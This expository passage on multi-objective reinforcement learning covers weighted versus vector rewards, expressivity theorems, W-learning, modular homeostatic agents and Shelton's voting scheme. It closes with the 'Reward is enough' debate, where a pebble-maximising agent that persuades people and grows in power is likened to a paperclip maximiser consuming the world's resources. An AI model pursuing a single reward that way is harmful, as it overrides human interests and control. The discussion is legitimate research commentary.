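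Mertens and colleagues add another possibility, which is to score every step separately and add up the scores. Three plans for two evenings show how much the timing matters:

| Plan | Minimum of the average totals | Average of each run's minimum | Sum of each evening's minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing twice | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Meadow, then pool | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toss a coin, then spend both evenings at the meadow or both at the pool | 1 | 0 | 0 |

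A deer that can store food and water for a day should alternate, and one that needs both every night should stay at the clearing. A weighted sum can't represent this difference. With equal weights, the clearing scores 0.8 and the other two plans score 1, whichever way we calculate them.

One goal may also involve several timescales. Mertens and colleagues describe a company whose three workers handle toxic substances. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, and smaller doses do harm as they build up over months. In their model, the most skilled worker takes in 17.5 units a day on the most toxic task and the least skilled takes in 56. Harm rises steeply at around 25 units a day or 400 a month, then levels off. If we ignore random variation, it is better on the daily curve to give the task to the most skilled worker. Over 30 days, however, that worker takes in 525 units. On the monthly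 curve, it is slightly better to give the task to the least skilled worker every day, because the curve is almost flat far above 400 units and the other two workers stay well below 400. No responsible employer would adopt that schedule, which is a good reason to consider both timescales. Mertens and colleagues say that existing methods don't optimise for several timescales at once.

### The Procrastinator's Peril

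Weighted sums can also fail when balance doesn't matter, if the channels discount the future at different rates. Pitis calls his example the Procrastinator's Peril. Each day an agent either works or plays. Play brings a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so the agent cares mostly about playing today. Work brings 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9, so work tomorrow is worth nearly as much as work today. The agent values a plan by adding its value for play to its value for work:

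| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3.00 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3.00 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on, so the agent plays. The next day it faces the same four plans with the same values, and it plays again. It does this every day and ends up following the plan worth 1.00, the worst of the four.

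Today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent plans to work. When tomorrow comes, the values are 0.5 and 0.3, and the agent prefers to play. Each channel is consistent by itself, since it shrinks every reward by the same factor for each day of delay, but adding the two together causes the reversal.

No fixed weights produce an agent that plays once and then works. If we multiply the value of play by any number above 0.6, the agent prefers playing today to working today, but always prefers work for days far enough ahead. It therefore keeps planning to work and never does. With any number below 0.6, it works every day and misses the one day of play that would have improved its plan.

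### Pitis's impossibility theorem

Pitis proves that the problem is general. His theorem concerns rules for combining the preferences of several channels into one overall preference, and it shows that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- Harsanyi's two premises hold: all the preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the agent is indifferent whenever every channel is.
- All of these preferences are *dynamically consistent*, which means that today's ranking of plans for tomorrow is the same as tomorrow's ranking of them.
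- The rule works for any channels that meet these conditions, including channels with different discount factors, and every channel can affect the result.

The theorem also assumes that preferences about the future depend only on the present state, not on how the agent got there. This assumption is easy to miss because it isn't one of the numbered axioms.

The proof compares two ways of calculating the same quantity. Take two futures that could follow the same first step, and let D₁ and D₂ be the differences between them on each channel once that step is over. By Harsanyi's theorem, the overall value is a weighted sum, with weights w₁ and w₂. Before the step, we can discount each channel by its own factor and then combine them, which makes the overall difference

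w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂

Or we can combine the channels first and then apply the agent's overall discount factor γ:

γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂)

The results must be equal. If two futures have the same value in the second channel but different values in the first, D₂ is 0 and the equation holds only if γ = γ₁. If they have the same value in the first channel but different values in the second, it holds only if γ = γ₂. The two channels must therefore have the same discount factor, but the rule was supposed to work for channels with different discount factors.

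The conflict would disappear if one discount rate were objectively correct for every channel, a possibility Pitis leaves open. A deer might have something close to such a rate. If it discounts later rewards only because it may die before they arrive, the same chance of death applies to food and to water. This is harder to argue for a robot that serves two people, one of whom is simply more patient.

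### Remembering one number for each objective

Pitis's own solution is to let the weights depend on the past. After each step, the agent multiplies each channel's weight by that channel's discount factor and divides it by the overall one. Only the ratio of the weights affects the next choice, so we can set the overall factor to 1 here. The procrastinator starts with a weight of 1 on both channels:

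- On the first day, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays.
- On the second day, the weights are 0.5 and 0.9. Play is worth 0.25 and work 0.27, so it works.
- On the third day, the weights are 0.25 and 0.81. Play is worth 0.125 and work 0.243, so it works again.

From then on the gap in favour of work keeps growing in relative terms, and the agent carries out the plan worth 3.20. It needs to remember only one number for each objective, whereas the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. When the discount factors are constant, as they are here, the weights depend only on how many days have passed, so the agent could count the days instead. If we include the remembered numbers in the agent's situation, its reward is Markov again, just as including thirst in the deer's observations made a single reward work earlier.

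Under this repair, the agent on the first day gets to play, and the agent on every later day has to follow the first day's plan. Pitis thinks this is a strong objection when the days stand for generations, since people today shouldn't have to carry out their ancestors' preferences for ever. He suggests resetting the weights every so often. Playing once and then working for 30 days already earns about 3.09, more than working for ever, so the agent on the first day loses little if its plan expires after a month. An agent that resets its weights plays once in each period. Alternatively, the influence of earlier days can fade gradually. Both methods give up a little dynamic consistency. The theorem doesn't determine how much to give up, which is a question of fairness.

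### Which goals a scalar Markov reward can express

If all the channels have the same discount factor, Pitis's problem disappears, but a single Markov reward still can't express the goal of balancing the channels. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) treat a goal as a ranking of all policies that depends only on how much of each reward a policy earns on average. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce such a ranking only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does.

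A simple example is an agent that repeatedly chooses between one unit of one reward and one unit of another, and wants the smaller of its two totals to be as large as possible. Its best choice may depend on what it has received so far, whereas any Markov reward can be maximised by a policy that ignores the past.

An agent can also balance its totals on average without memory, by tossing a coin every time. A scalar reward still can't express the goal. Suppose the deer goes to the meadow with probability *p* each evening and otherwise to the pool. The lower of its two average rewards rises until *p* is one half and then falls. Under a scalar reward, the value of the policy is a linear function of *p*, so it can't have a peak in the middle. It is either highest at one end or the same for every *p*, in which case going to the meadow every evening is as good as tossing a coin.

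Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to three other goals:

- a lexical ordering of the rewards
- reaching a threshold on as many rewards as possible
- maximising one reward while another stays above a threshold

None of these goals can be expressed as a scalar Markov reward, except in special cases where the conflict between the rewards disappears. For example, if food is always scarcer than water whatever the deer does, maximising the worst channel means maximising food.

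These results depend on requiring the reward to rank *every* policy correctly. If a designer only wants one particular policy to come out best, and that policy uses no memory or randomness, a scalar reward can always achieve this by giving 0 for the actions the policy would take and −1 for all others. Skalse and Abate defend the stronger requirement because learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies they do find. This is a fair point, but a designer may not need to rank every possible policy. With a finite number of policies that don't randomise, a large enough weight on the first reward reproduces a lexical ordering of them exactly. This method fails only when we include policies that randomise, because these can differ by arbitrarily small amounts on the first reward.

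The same paper shows that goals involving only one reward can be hard to express too. Someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 units to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Economists usually describe this caution with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as the total grows. Skalse and Abate proved that, when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can transform the totals in this way for all possible histories, because any Markov reward that ranks the histories in the same order gives totals that differ from the originals only in their zero and unit. The exception is an environment that branches like a tree, so that only one path leads to each situation. The agent's present situation then reveals its whole past, and a reward that depends on that situation can transform the totals in any way.

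### One or the other, but not both

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a still smaller example. The agent has two states and two actions. It should take a different action in each state, but it doesn't matter which action goes with which state. Suppose the deer spends alternate evenings on the east and west sides of a valley and can graze or drink on either. It should graze on one side and drink on the other.

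No scalar Markov reward makes both "graze east, drink west" and "drink east, graze west" better than "always graze" and "always drink". The value of a policy is the value of what the deer does in the east plus the value of what it does in the west. The values of the first two policies therefore have the same sum as the values of the last two, because each pair includes grazing and drinking on both sides. If the first two are equally valuable and neither of the others is better, all four must be equally valuable.

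Abel and colleagues tested how common such goals are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions, and checking whether some reward made exactly those policies optimal. In nearly every condition, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. A random set of policies may not be a goal anyone would want, so these shares don't measure how often real goals lack a suitable reward. The paper also gives an efficient way to find a suitable reward when one exists.

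Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, showed that a vector reward can handle the two-state example. In terms of the deer, one channel gives +1 for each drink and the other gives −1, while grazing gives 0 on both. A policy is acceptable if its value is at least 2 on the first channel and at least −8 on the second. With a discount factor of 0.9, the four policies have these values:

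| Policy | First channel | Second channel | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always graze | 0 | 0 | no |
| Graze east, drink west | 4.7 | −4.7 | yes |
| Drink east, graze west | 5.3 | −5.3 | yes |
| Always drink | 10 | −10 | no |

(The two middle policies differ slightly because the deer starts in the east.)

Miura also found when this works in general. He describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A vector reward with thresholds can separate the good policies from the bad ones if and only if no bad policy has the same frequencies as a mixture of good ones. A single reward with a single threshold can do so only if no mixture of good policies matches any mixture of bad ones. The valley fails this stricter condition, since an even mixture of the two good policies has the same frequencies as an even mixture of the two bad ones.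 If none of the policies randomise, a vector reward works whenever no good policy has the same frequencies as a bad one. It never needs more channels than there are bad policies.

Vector Markov rewards therefore express more than scalar ones. In the valley, the extra power comes from having two thresholds, which together require the amount of drinking to be neither too low nor too high. The second channel contains no new information, because it is the first with its sign reversed. A single number could do the same job if it measured how far the total was from 5, but that number would not be a sum of rewards for separate steps. Miura's method only sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, so an agent with several acceptable policies would need something else to choose among them.

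### Objectives that come with different beliefs

So far, every channel has been based on the same predictions. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, consider a robot that divides a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob, who disagree about the facts. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

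If the robot always splits the cake, each owner gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the cake is red and to Bob when it is green, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a fixed weighted sum can't follow the policy. If *r* is the weight on Alice, giving her the whole cake scores 30*r*, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − *r*), and splitting it scores 20. The colour doesn't affect these scores, so the robot could only switch between Alice and Bob if both options tied for the best score. They tie only when *r* is one half, and then each scores 15, which is less than the 20 for splitting.

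The weights have to change instead. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) proves how they must change if the robot is to follow a policy that can't be made better for one owner without being made worse for the other, with each owner judging by their own beliefs. The robot multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that this owner gave to what the robot has observed. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, they become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the cake now scores 27, splitting it scores 20 and giving it to Bob scores 3. The calculation resembles how a statistician updates beliefs on new evidence, but here it changes how much each owner's wishes count. If the owners have the same beliefs, both weights are multiplied by the same number and their ratio stays fixed, as in Harsanyi's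 theorem.

Desai and colleagues tested this with a simulated robot on a grid. One owner wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed its moves always succeeded. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was slippery, so that one move in five failed. On firm ground, the robot first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves in a row. Eight successes are about six times as likely on firm ground as on slippery ground, so the ratio of the weights had shifted sixfold towards goal 1. When the ground really was slippery, the first slip reduced the weight on goal 1 to zero, because the owner who wanted goal 1 had considered a slip impossible.

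Pitis objects that this kind of bargain is wasteful if the robot knows more than its owners. Whatever the real chance of a red cake, the bet gives one person 30 and the other nothing, while splitting the cake would give them 40 between them. If both colours are equally likely, each can expect only 15 from the bet. Alice and Bob both think they gain from it, but no single set of beliefs supports them both. Pitis suggests trying to bring their beliefs together first. A designer can use Desai and colleagues' theorem to work out what two people would accept given their present beliefs, which is useful in a negotiation but isn't the same as what would be best for them. The theorem also matters less for an animal, unless its separate channels somehow make their own conflicting predictions.

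### Scores for whole histories

The robot's weights change only if we recalculate them after each observation. Before the robot sees anything, the same policy maximises a fixed weighted sum, as long as the sum covers the complete policy and uses Alice's beliefs for her part and Bob's for his. Similarly, the procrastinator can rank all its plans by single numbers on the first day, and 3.20 is the highest. The deer can score each complete history by the lower of its total food and total water.

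These results rule out a scalar reward that is *fixed*, *memoryless* and *additive*, meaning that the same step always earns the same number, whatever came before it, and the numbers are added up. Without the requirement of memorylessness, a scalar reward can express the deer's score for a whole history. Suppose the reward for an evening is the amount by which it raises the lower total. A visit to the pool then earns 1 after an evening at the meadow and 0 after another evening at the pool. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the right score, but the deer needs to know its totals to calculate each reward. Mertens and colleagues make the same point about their toxic doses, which the agent has to track as part of its state.

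Some goals cannot be expressed even by scoring individual histories. Suppose a deer scores each policy by the lower of its average food and average water. It is indifferent between the meadow and the pool, which both score 0, but prefers a coin toss between them, which scores 0.5. This preference violates the independence axiom, so no score for individual histories can explain it, although a score for whole policies can. If both rewards can vary continuously, no assignment of single numbers can reproduce a lexical ordering.

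Abel and colleagues set aside rewards that depend on the agent's whole history, partly because the number of possible histories grows so fast that learning from them may be hopeless. But the deer needs to remember only two running totals, and Pitis's agent needs one number for each objective.

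## Agents that keep rewards separate until they act

An agent that keeps separate totals of food and water still has to choose one action at a time, so it must at some point resolve conflicts between the two. In standard reinforcement learning, the designer does this at the start by combining each step's rewards into one number, and the agent learns only from that number. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues point out in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (2022) that an agent can instead learn about each reward separately and resolve the conflict only when it selects an action.

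An agent that combines its rewards only when it acts can still have an exchange rate between them. A quick test is to multiply every reward on one channel by ten, as changing the units did to the robot deer's food rewards. If the agent's choices change, the units were acting as an exchange rate.

### Learning first and weighing later

In *multi-policy learning*, the agent receives a vector of rewards and learns how much of each reward a set of policies would bring. It applies a trade-off only when it has to choose among them. Of the deer's two three-evening plans, going to the meadow twice and then to the pool is worth (9.5, 3.24) in food and water, while going to the pool first is worth (8.55, 4). Starting at the meadow brings 0.95 more food and 0.76 less water, so it is better whenever a unit of food is worth more than 0.8 units of water. If the deer knows both vectors, it can change plans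 as soon as its exchange rate changes. If it had learned only the scalar values, 5.744 and 5.82, it couldn't work out what the plans would be worth under other weights.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue for vector rewards partly because an agent that uses them can adapt almost immediately if its goal changes. This is possible because the agent can learn how other policies would perform on every reward channel while it follows the one that suits its present goal.

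The drawback is how much the agent has to store. Over three evenings, the deer can choose between meadow and pool in eight ways, and no plan dominates another, because every plan with more food has less water. If the deer will only use weighted sums, it needs just two plans, always going to the meadow and always going to the pool, since whichever place is better on one evening is better on all of them. But if it wants the smaller of its two totals to be as large as possible, it should graze once and then drink twice, for totals of 5 for food and 6.84 for water. To be ready for any trade-off, it must keep all eight plans, and for ten evenings it would need 1,024.

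An agent with this design can learn without an exchange rate between its rewards, but it needs a rate, or some other rule, before it can choose among the policies it has learned.

### Ranking the channels

One such rule is a lexical ordering, which uses the second channel only to break ties on the first. Multiplying the food rewards by ten makes no difference, because the agent never compares an amount of food with an amount of anything else. This really does avoid an exchange rate, but it can be very costly. Suppose a deer ranks safety above food and has four places to choose from:

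| Place | Chance of escaping the wolves | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Thicket | 99.99% | 1 |
| Meadow | 99.98% | 5 |
| Orchard | 99.95% | 5.1 |
| Riverbank | 99.94% | 50 |

The deer goes to the thicket, the safest place available. Compared with the riverbank, it gives up 49 units of food to avoid an extra risk of one in 2,000. If it needs two units of food a night, it will starve by following the rule.

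A threshold seems more reasonable. Suppose the deer accepts any place that is at least 99.95% safe and takes the one with the most food. It now goes to the orchard and gets 5.1 units. But a deer with a fixed exchange rate between food and risk of death would never choose the orchard. It would go to the riverbank if it treated death as a loss of less than 98,000 units of food, and to the thicket if it treated death as a loss of more than 98,000.

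The threshold rule goes wrong because it gives danger almost no weight on one side of the threshold and overwhelming weight on the other. Choosing the orchard over the meadow makes sense only if death is no worse than losing about 333 units of food, while choosing the orchard over the riverbank makes sense only if death is at least as bad as losing 449,000. A threshold therefore works best where the harm itself changes abruptly, as for a deer that dies below two units of food and is fine above them.

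Even a strict ordering can create a trade-off by accident. If the deer can judge safety only to the nearest whole per cent, all four places seem 100% safe, so it goes to the riverbank for the food. The risk it takes for food then depends on how precisely it can judge safety.

### Brooks's layered robots

Rodney Brooks built a fixed order of priorities into robots in the 1980s. In one design, the bottom layer steered the robot away from obstacles, the middle layer made it wander, and the top layer sent it to explore distant places. Each layer linked sensors to motors, and the wiring let a higher layer take over by suppressing signals in a lower one. The robot received no reward and calculated no values.

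Kaye and Spurrett's *Robots in casinos* starts from these robots because they look like counterexamples to the common-currency view. Control is spread across the layers, and no part of the robot ranks all its possible actions. The example shows convincingly that a robot can choose without a common scale, but less convincingly that it can choose well. Suppose we add a layer that sends a cleaning robot to its charger whenever the battery falls below 20%. The robot will abandon a room with one minute of work left, and it will drive past a free charger at 21%. To do better, it would have to weigh the charge against the work. It can't learn how much a charge is worth at that moment by sensing the room, which is why Spurrett objects to letting the world serve as its own model.

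However, distributed control is compatible with a common scale. Each layer could send a strength with its command, and the agent could carry out the strongest command without a central part that compares them all. Humphrys (1996), in *Action Selection methods using Reinforcement Learning*, built agents of this kind, and he treats a Brooks-like hierarchy as the special case in which the higher layers are always stronger when they have something to do. He also compared the two approaches in a simulated house robot that had to pick up dirt, return to its plug, watch strangers and put out fires. A strict hierarchy he wrote by hand scored 8.6 points per 100 steps, while his best learned system scored 18.2.

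### The module with the most to lose

Humphrys gives each goal its own module, which learns only from its own reward. For every situation *x* and action *a*, the module learns a *Q-value*, Q(x, a), which is its expected total discounted reward if the agent takes that action and then always takes the actions that are best for that module. Each module proposes the action with its highest Q-value.

The simplest way to settle a disagreement is to obey the module with the largest Q-value. Humphrys's alternative, *W-learning*, obeys the module that would lose the most if another module had its way. Suppose the deer comes to a fork:

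| Module | Upper path | Lower path | Loss if overruled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Water | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The largest Q-value is 1.1, so under the simple rule the deer takes the upper path and gets no water. Under W-learning, the water module wins by 0.9 to 0.1, so the deer takes the lower path. It gets 0.9 of water and gives up 0.1 of food.

A module may not know in advance what another module's action will do to it, so it learns its loss, W, by being overruled. Suppose it proposed action *a*, but another module's action led to reward *r* and a new situation *y*. It then moves its estimate of W towards

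Q(x, a) − (r + γ max Q(y, b))

The first term is the module's estimate of the value of getting its preferred action. The bracket is the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action *b* now available. Only the losing modules update W. The winner loses nothing while in control, so updating its W would pull it down to zero, and control would pass back and forth forever.

W-learning also reduces a kind of dithering that Marvin Minsky described. An animal that feeds in the north and drinks in the south may waste its life walking between them if it always serves whichever need is greater. In W-learning, a module loses more from being overruled for one step when its reward is close. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the reward is worth 1, a one-step delay reduces its value by 0.1 when the reward is immediately available and by about 0.035 when it is ten steps farther away. An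 animal with grass in front of it will therefore keep eating unless the reward for reaching the distant water is nearly three times as large.

Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, apply a similar idea to where a simulated walker looks. The walker can look at only one thing at a time, so it looks wherever uncertainty would otherwise lose it the most reward. This worked better than looking at things in turn or at random.

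These losses have to be on the same scale. If the deer records food in tenths of a unit, the food module's Q-values at the fork become 11 and 10. Its loss is now 1.0, more than the water module's 0.9, so the deer takes the upper path. Adding a constant to both of a module's Q-values would not change its loss. W-learning therefore doesn't need a common zero, but it does need a way to convert between the modules' units.

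Humphrys accepts that the Q-values must be "all judged on the same scale", but he doesn't see this as a restriction because a designer has to adjust the modules' strengths anyway. He adjusted them with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. In one winning set, the reward was 0.93 for picking up dirt and 0.01 for reaching the plug. The search scored each set by the whole robot's performance on a single measure, so the relative sizes of the modules' rewards depended on a common scale that the modules had no access to. He also considered dividing each module's loss by the spread of its Q-values, but this would have cancelled any change he made to a module's strength, so he couldn't have tuned the robot.

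The best scores he found with each method, per 100 steps, were:

| Method | Score | Values to store |
|---|---|---|
| One learner with a combined reward | 6.3 | 10,800,000 |
| Strict hierarchy written by hand | 8.6 | – |
| W-learning, where modules see only what concerns them | 13.4 | 1,600 |
| W-learning, where modules see the whole situation | 14.9 | 9,601,440 |
| Largest Q-value wins | 15.3 | 1,440 |
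| W-learning, where modules calculate their losses directly | 18.2 | 1,440 |

The single learner did worst even though it learned from the same measure that Humphrys used for scoring. He accepts that nothing can beat such a learner in a world small enough for it to store every value exactly. This world was too large for that, so the learner had to generalise with a neural network, and he thinks small or rare rewards got lost in the process. The modules had much easier tasks, because the fire module, for instance, could ignore dirt. The results are good evidence that learning rewards separately can be efficient, but no evidence that an agent can do without exchange rates, because every successful set of modules had well-chosen ones.

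W-learning can also settle on a needlessly bad action. Humphrys gives an example with three modules. No module loses anything when the agent obeys module 1, but module 1 loses 3 units when the agent obeys module 2, and module 2 loses 9 when the agent obeys module 3. If module 3 happens to start in charge, module 2 learns a W of 9 and takes over. Module 1 then learns a W of only 3, which isn't enough to displace module 2, so the agent keeps losing 3 units when it could lose none.

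W-learning also chooses only among the modules' favourite actions. Suppose the meadow brings the deer's two modules rewards of (1, 0), the pool (0, 1) and a clearing (0.6, 0.6). W-learning sends the deer to the meadow or the pool, and one module loses 1. At the clearing, each would lose only 0.4. A rule that chose the action with the smallest maximum loss to any module would send the deer to the clearing. Humphrys describes this rule but didn't test it.

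### Adding the values of separate learners

Adding up the modules' Q-values for each action and taking the highest total also finds the clearing, which scores 1.2, while the meadow and the pool score 1 each. Humphrys didn't test this method either, but he expected it to neglect minorities. If one module would lose 0.5 under one action and three others would lose 0.3 each under the alternative, W-learning takes the alternative to spare the one module, whereas adding takes the first action because its total loss is smaller.

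Adding the modules' values treats one unit of any reward as worth one unit of any other. If every module evaluates the same policy, the sum of their values equals the value a single learner would give that policy for the sum of the rewards. Any difference in behaviour must then come from how well the agents learn.

Problems arise when each module instead assumes that it will be in control from the next step on. Suppose the deer can go left for food worth 1, go right for water worth 1, or wait, and it can't come back once it has gone. With a discount factor of 0.9, each module values waiting at 0.9, because it expects to get its own way a step later:

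| Action | Food module | Water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The deer waits. Nothing has changed on the next step, so it waits again and, like Buridan's ass, never chooses. Rothkopf and Ballard avoid this with a learning rule called SARSA, in which each module learns from the action the whole agent actually takes next. If the deer keeps waiting, both modules learn that waiting brings no reward, and the deer eventually goes one way or the other.

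Their walker is an animated figure on a pavement, with separate modules for staying on the pavement, picking up litter and avoiding obstacles. They also deal with a harder case, in which the agent receives only one overall reward. Each module then estimates its share by subtracting the other active modules' estimates of their own shares from that reward. This works because different modules are active at different times. If food and water together bring 7, food and shelter bring 6, and water and shelter bring 5, then food must be worth 4, water 3 and shelter 2. If all three modules were always active, the agent would receive only a total of 9 and couldn't divide it. In this version the modules get a common currency from the overall reward, so they can't show how an agent might manage without one.

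The best-known experiments with summed learners are by Dulberg and colleagues. In their 2022 experiments, agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place, and had to maintain four internal levels. Every level started at 0.5, had a setpoint of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step. The agent saw the nine squares around it and had 30,000 steps to learn and survive, with no practice beforehand. One kind of agent had a single network, which learned from Keramati and Gutkin's combined measure of need. The other had four smaller networks, one for each need, and added their Q-values. Both kinds had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

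Agents of this sort usually start by acting at random and gradually stop doing so. The researchers varied the length of this random phase from 1 step to 10,000. The single learner improved as the phase grew longer. With a one-step phase, the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with a phase of any length. This is probably because different needs guide the agent at different times. While the agent seeks water, its food network learns about places that hunger alone would never have led it to.

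Halfway through, at step 15,000, the researchers also fixed one internal level at 20, far above any the agents had experienced. The single learner's other three levels went off course and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept its other three steady.

The two kinds of agent differed in their rewards as well as in having one network or four. Under the single learner's formula, one large need shrinks the reward for meeting the others, whereas each module's reward depended only on its own need. Once one level is stuck 15 units from its setpoint, restoring another that is one unit short earns the single learner about 0.002 and the corresponding module 1. The single learner therefore had almost no reward for looking after its other needs, which could explain much of its failure. A fairer test would give the single learner the sum of the modules' rewards.

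The experiment also made its four needs easier to weigh against each other than a real animal's needs, which don't come in matching units. All four had the same setpoint, starting level and rate of decline, so one unit of each could reasonably count the same.

*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), by the same researchers, tested the agents in simulations of a wider range of environments. The modular agents again explored without imposed randomness, coped better when the environment changed, and still maintained their levels well as the number of needs grew. The paper attributes the last two results to this built-in exploration and to more efficient internal representations. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the work as extending Keramati and Gutkin's theory with independent sub-agents that compete when the agent selects an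 action.

The language-model experiments of 2025 and 2026 described earlier are only indirectly relevant to this design, because their methods keep the rewards separate for only part of the training calculation and the finished model has no separate modules.

### One vote for each source

Sometimes nobody can say how much a unit of reward on one channel is worth on another. *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning* (Shelton, 2000) describes an imagined home entertainment system that chooses television programmes and that each resident can reward by turning a dial. A resident who habitually gives rewards twice as large as another's shouldn't get twice the control. The system can tell which of two policies a resident prefers, but it can't compare the size of her rewards with anyone else's.

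Shelton therefore limits each source's influence. Every source has one unit of voting effort to divide among all the situations the agent may face. If source *s* spends a share αₛ(x) on situation *x* and gives a fraction vₛ(x, a) of it to action *a*, the agent takes that action with probability

π(x, a) = Σ αₛ(x) vₛ(x, a) / Σ αₛ(x)

where the sums run over all the sources present. If one resident spends 0.8 of her effort on the choice between news and sport and votes for news, while another spends 0.2 and votes for sport, the system shows news 80% of the time. The second resident has more effort left for other choices.

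The system casts these votes on the residents' behalf. It estimates each resident's preferences from past rewards, then calculates votes for all of them such that no resident would gain if only her own votes changed, which game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. Shelton says that a resident therefore gains nothing by misreporting her rewards. The system stores the preferences rather than the votes because a good vote depends on who else is voting. For example, if one person wants only news and another wants an even mix of news and sport, the second should vote entirely for sport. If the first person then leaves the room, that vote would produce only sport.

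Shelton tested the method on two loops of corridor joined at a junction. One source rewarded trips round the left loop and the other rewarded trips round the right loop. The two sources put most of their votes on the junction, where they disagreed. The agent learned to pick a direction at random there and then go quickly round that loop. Averaging the two sources' ideal policies would have left it dithering near the junction. Adding the rewards would have let it circle one loop for ever, since either loop earned the same total. In another test, the agent delivered cargo to three receivers. When he removed one of them, the agent adjusted its deliveries without further learning.

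This method passes the units test. Multiplying one source's rewards by ten changes only a scaling constant in the estimate of that source's preferences, so the votes stay the same. The method also doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, because it produces a policy, often a random one, rather than a complete ranking of the options. It comes closer than the other designs described here to balancing several rewards without a common scale.

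It does so by fixing how much influence each source has, and making that influence equal is a substantial judgement. Equality is attractive for people who share a television, but much less so for an animal, since a slight itch would affect the deer's behaviour as much as severe thirst. The result also depends on how the designer counts sources. If grass and leaves are separate channels, eating gets two votes and drinking gets one.

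An equilibrium can also be worse for every source than some other policy. In the earlier example, the meadow gives (1, 0), the pool (0, 1) and the clearing (0.6, 0.6). Whatever the other does, the food source gains most by voting for the meadow and the water source by voting for the pool. The deer then tosses a coin and averages (0.5, 0.5), although the clearing would have given both sources more. The two would have to agree on the clearing, much as Wentworth and Lorell's pizza eaters had to make a deal.

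### Is one scalar reward enough?

The general dispute over whether to keep rewards separate began in earnest with *Reward is enough*. Silver and colleagues argue there that intelligence and its associated abilities can arise from maximising a single scalar reward. They see no special difficulty in handling several objectives, because "a scalar reward signal can represent weighted combinations of objectives". They also hold that multi-objective learning is a special case of the general problem, so solving the general problem solves it too.

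Vamplew and colleagues reverse this argument. A scalar is a vector with one entry, so a method for vectors also works for scalars, but the reverse isn't true. They also point to the goals that no weighted sum can express. They concede that a scalar reward is enough for some of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list, including imitation and acquiring knowledge. They doubt that it is enough for others, such as the sophisticated use of language, where a speaker may want to persuade someone today without losing that person's trust.

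The point about vectors and scalars is correct, but it leaves open whether an agent needs a common scale to choose between actions. Silver and colleagues can reply that an agent with a vector reward still needs a way to choose. Vamplew and colleagues suggest a utility function for this, which turns the vector into a single number. They object to combining rewards before the agent learns, but not to using a common scale when it chooses.

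In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough*, a short restatement of their argument, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2023) put more weight on flexibility. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as a flexible ability to achieve goals, but a scalar reward encodes one fixed weighting. The best reply is that a single reward can change with the agent's needs if the agent observes them, as it did for the thirsty deer. This works for changes the designer foresaw, but it doesn't help when she changes her mind about how much food matters, because the agent has never learned how much reward each policy brings on each channel.

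An agent trained on a single scalar reward might still develop several separate values of its own. Evolution, for example, selects only for reproductive success, yet it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water and company. Vamplew and colleagues accept this, and note that a taste receptor that responds to a nutrient gives an animal immediate feedback about a benefit that arrives much later. But they argue that an artificial agent would have to modify its own internal structure to develop separate rewards like these, and that it is more practical to build them in.

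The practical advice is sound, but the claim about structure seems too strong. Training a neural network already changes what its internal states represent. A network that senses its own hunger and thirst could come to predict food and water separately if this helped it to predict its reward. The more serious obstacle is that a combined reward leaves out information. Shelton notes that if a television system's reward is the number of people watching, the system can't tell from a reward of 2 which two people they are. It could in theory learn this from seeing who is in the room, but its designer knew it from the start. Separate drives also took a very long time to evolve, and they evolved over many generations rather than being learned by one animal from its own reproductive success.

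The two groups differ most sharply over safety. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects. To get more pebbles, it might learn to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and found a company. They use this example to show how much intelligence could grow from a simple reward. Vamplew and colleagues find this agent alarmingly similar to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, a superintelligent machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips.

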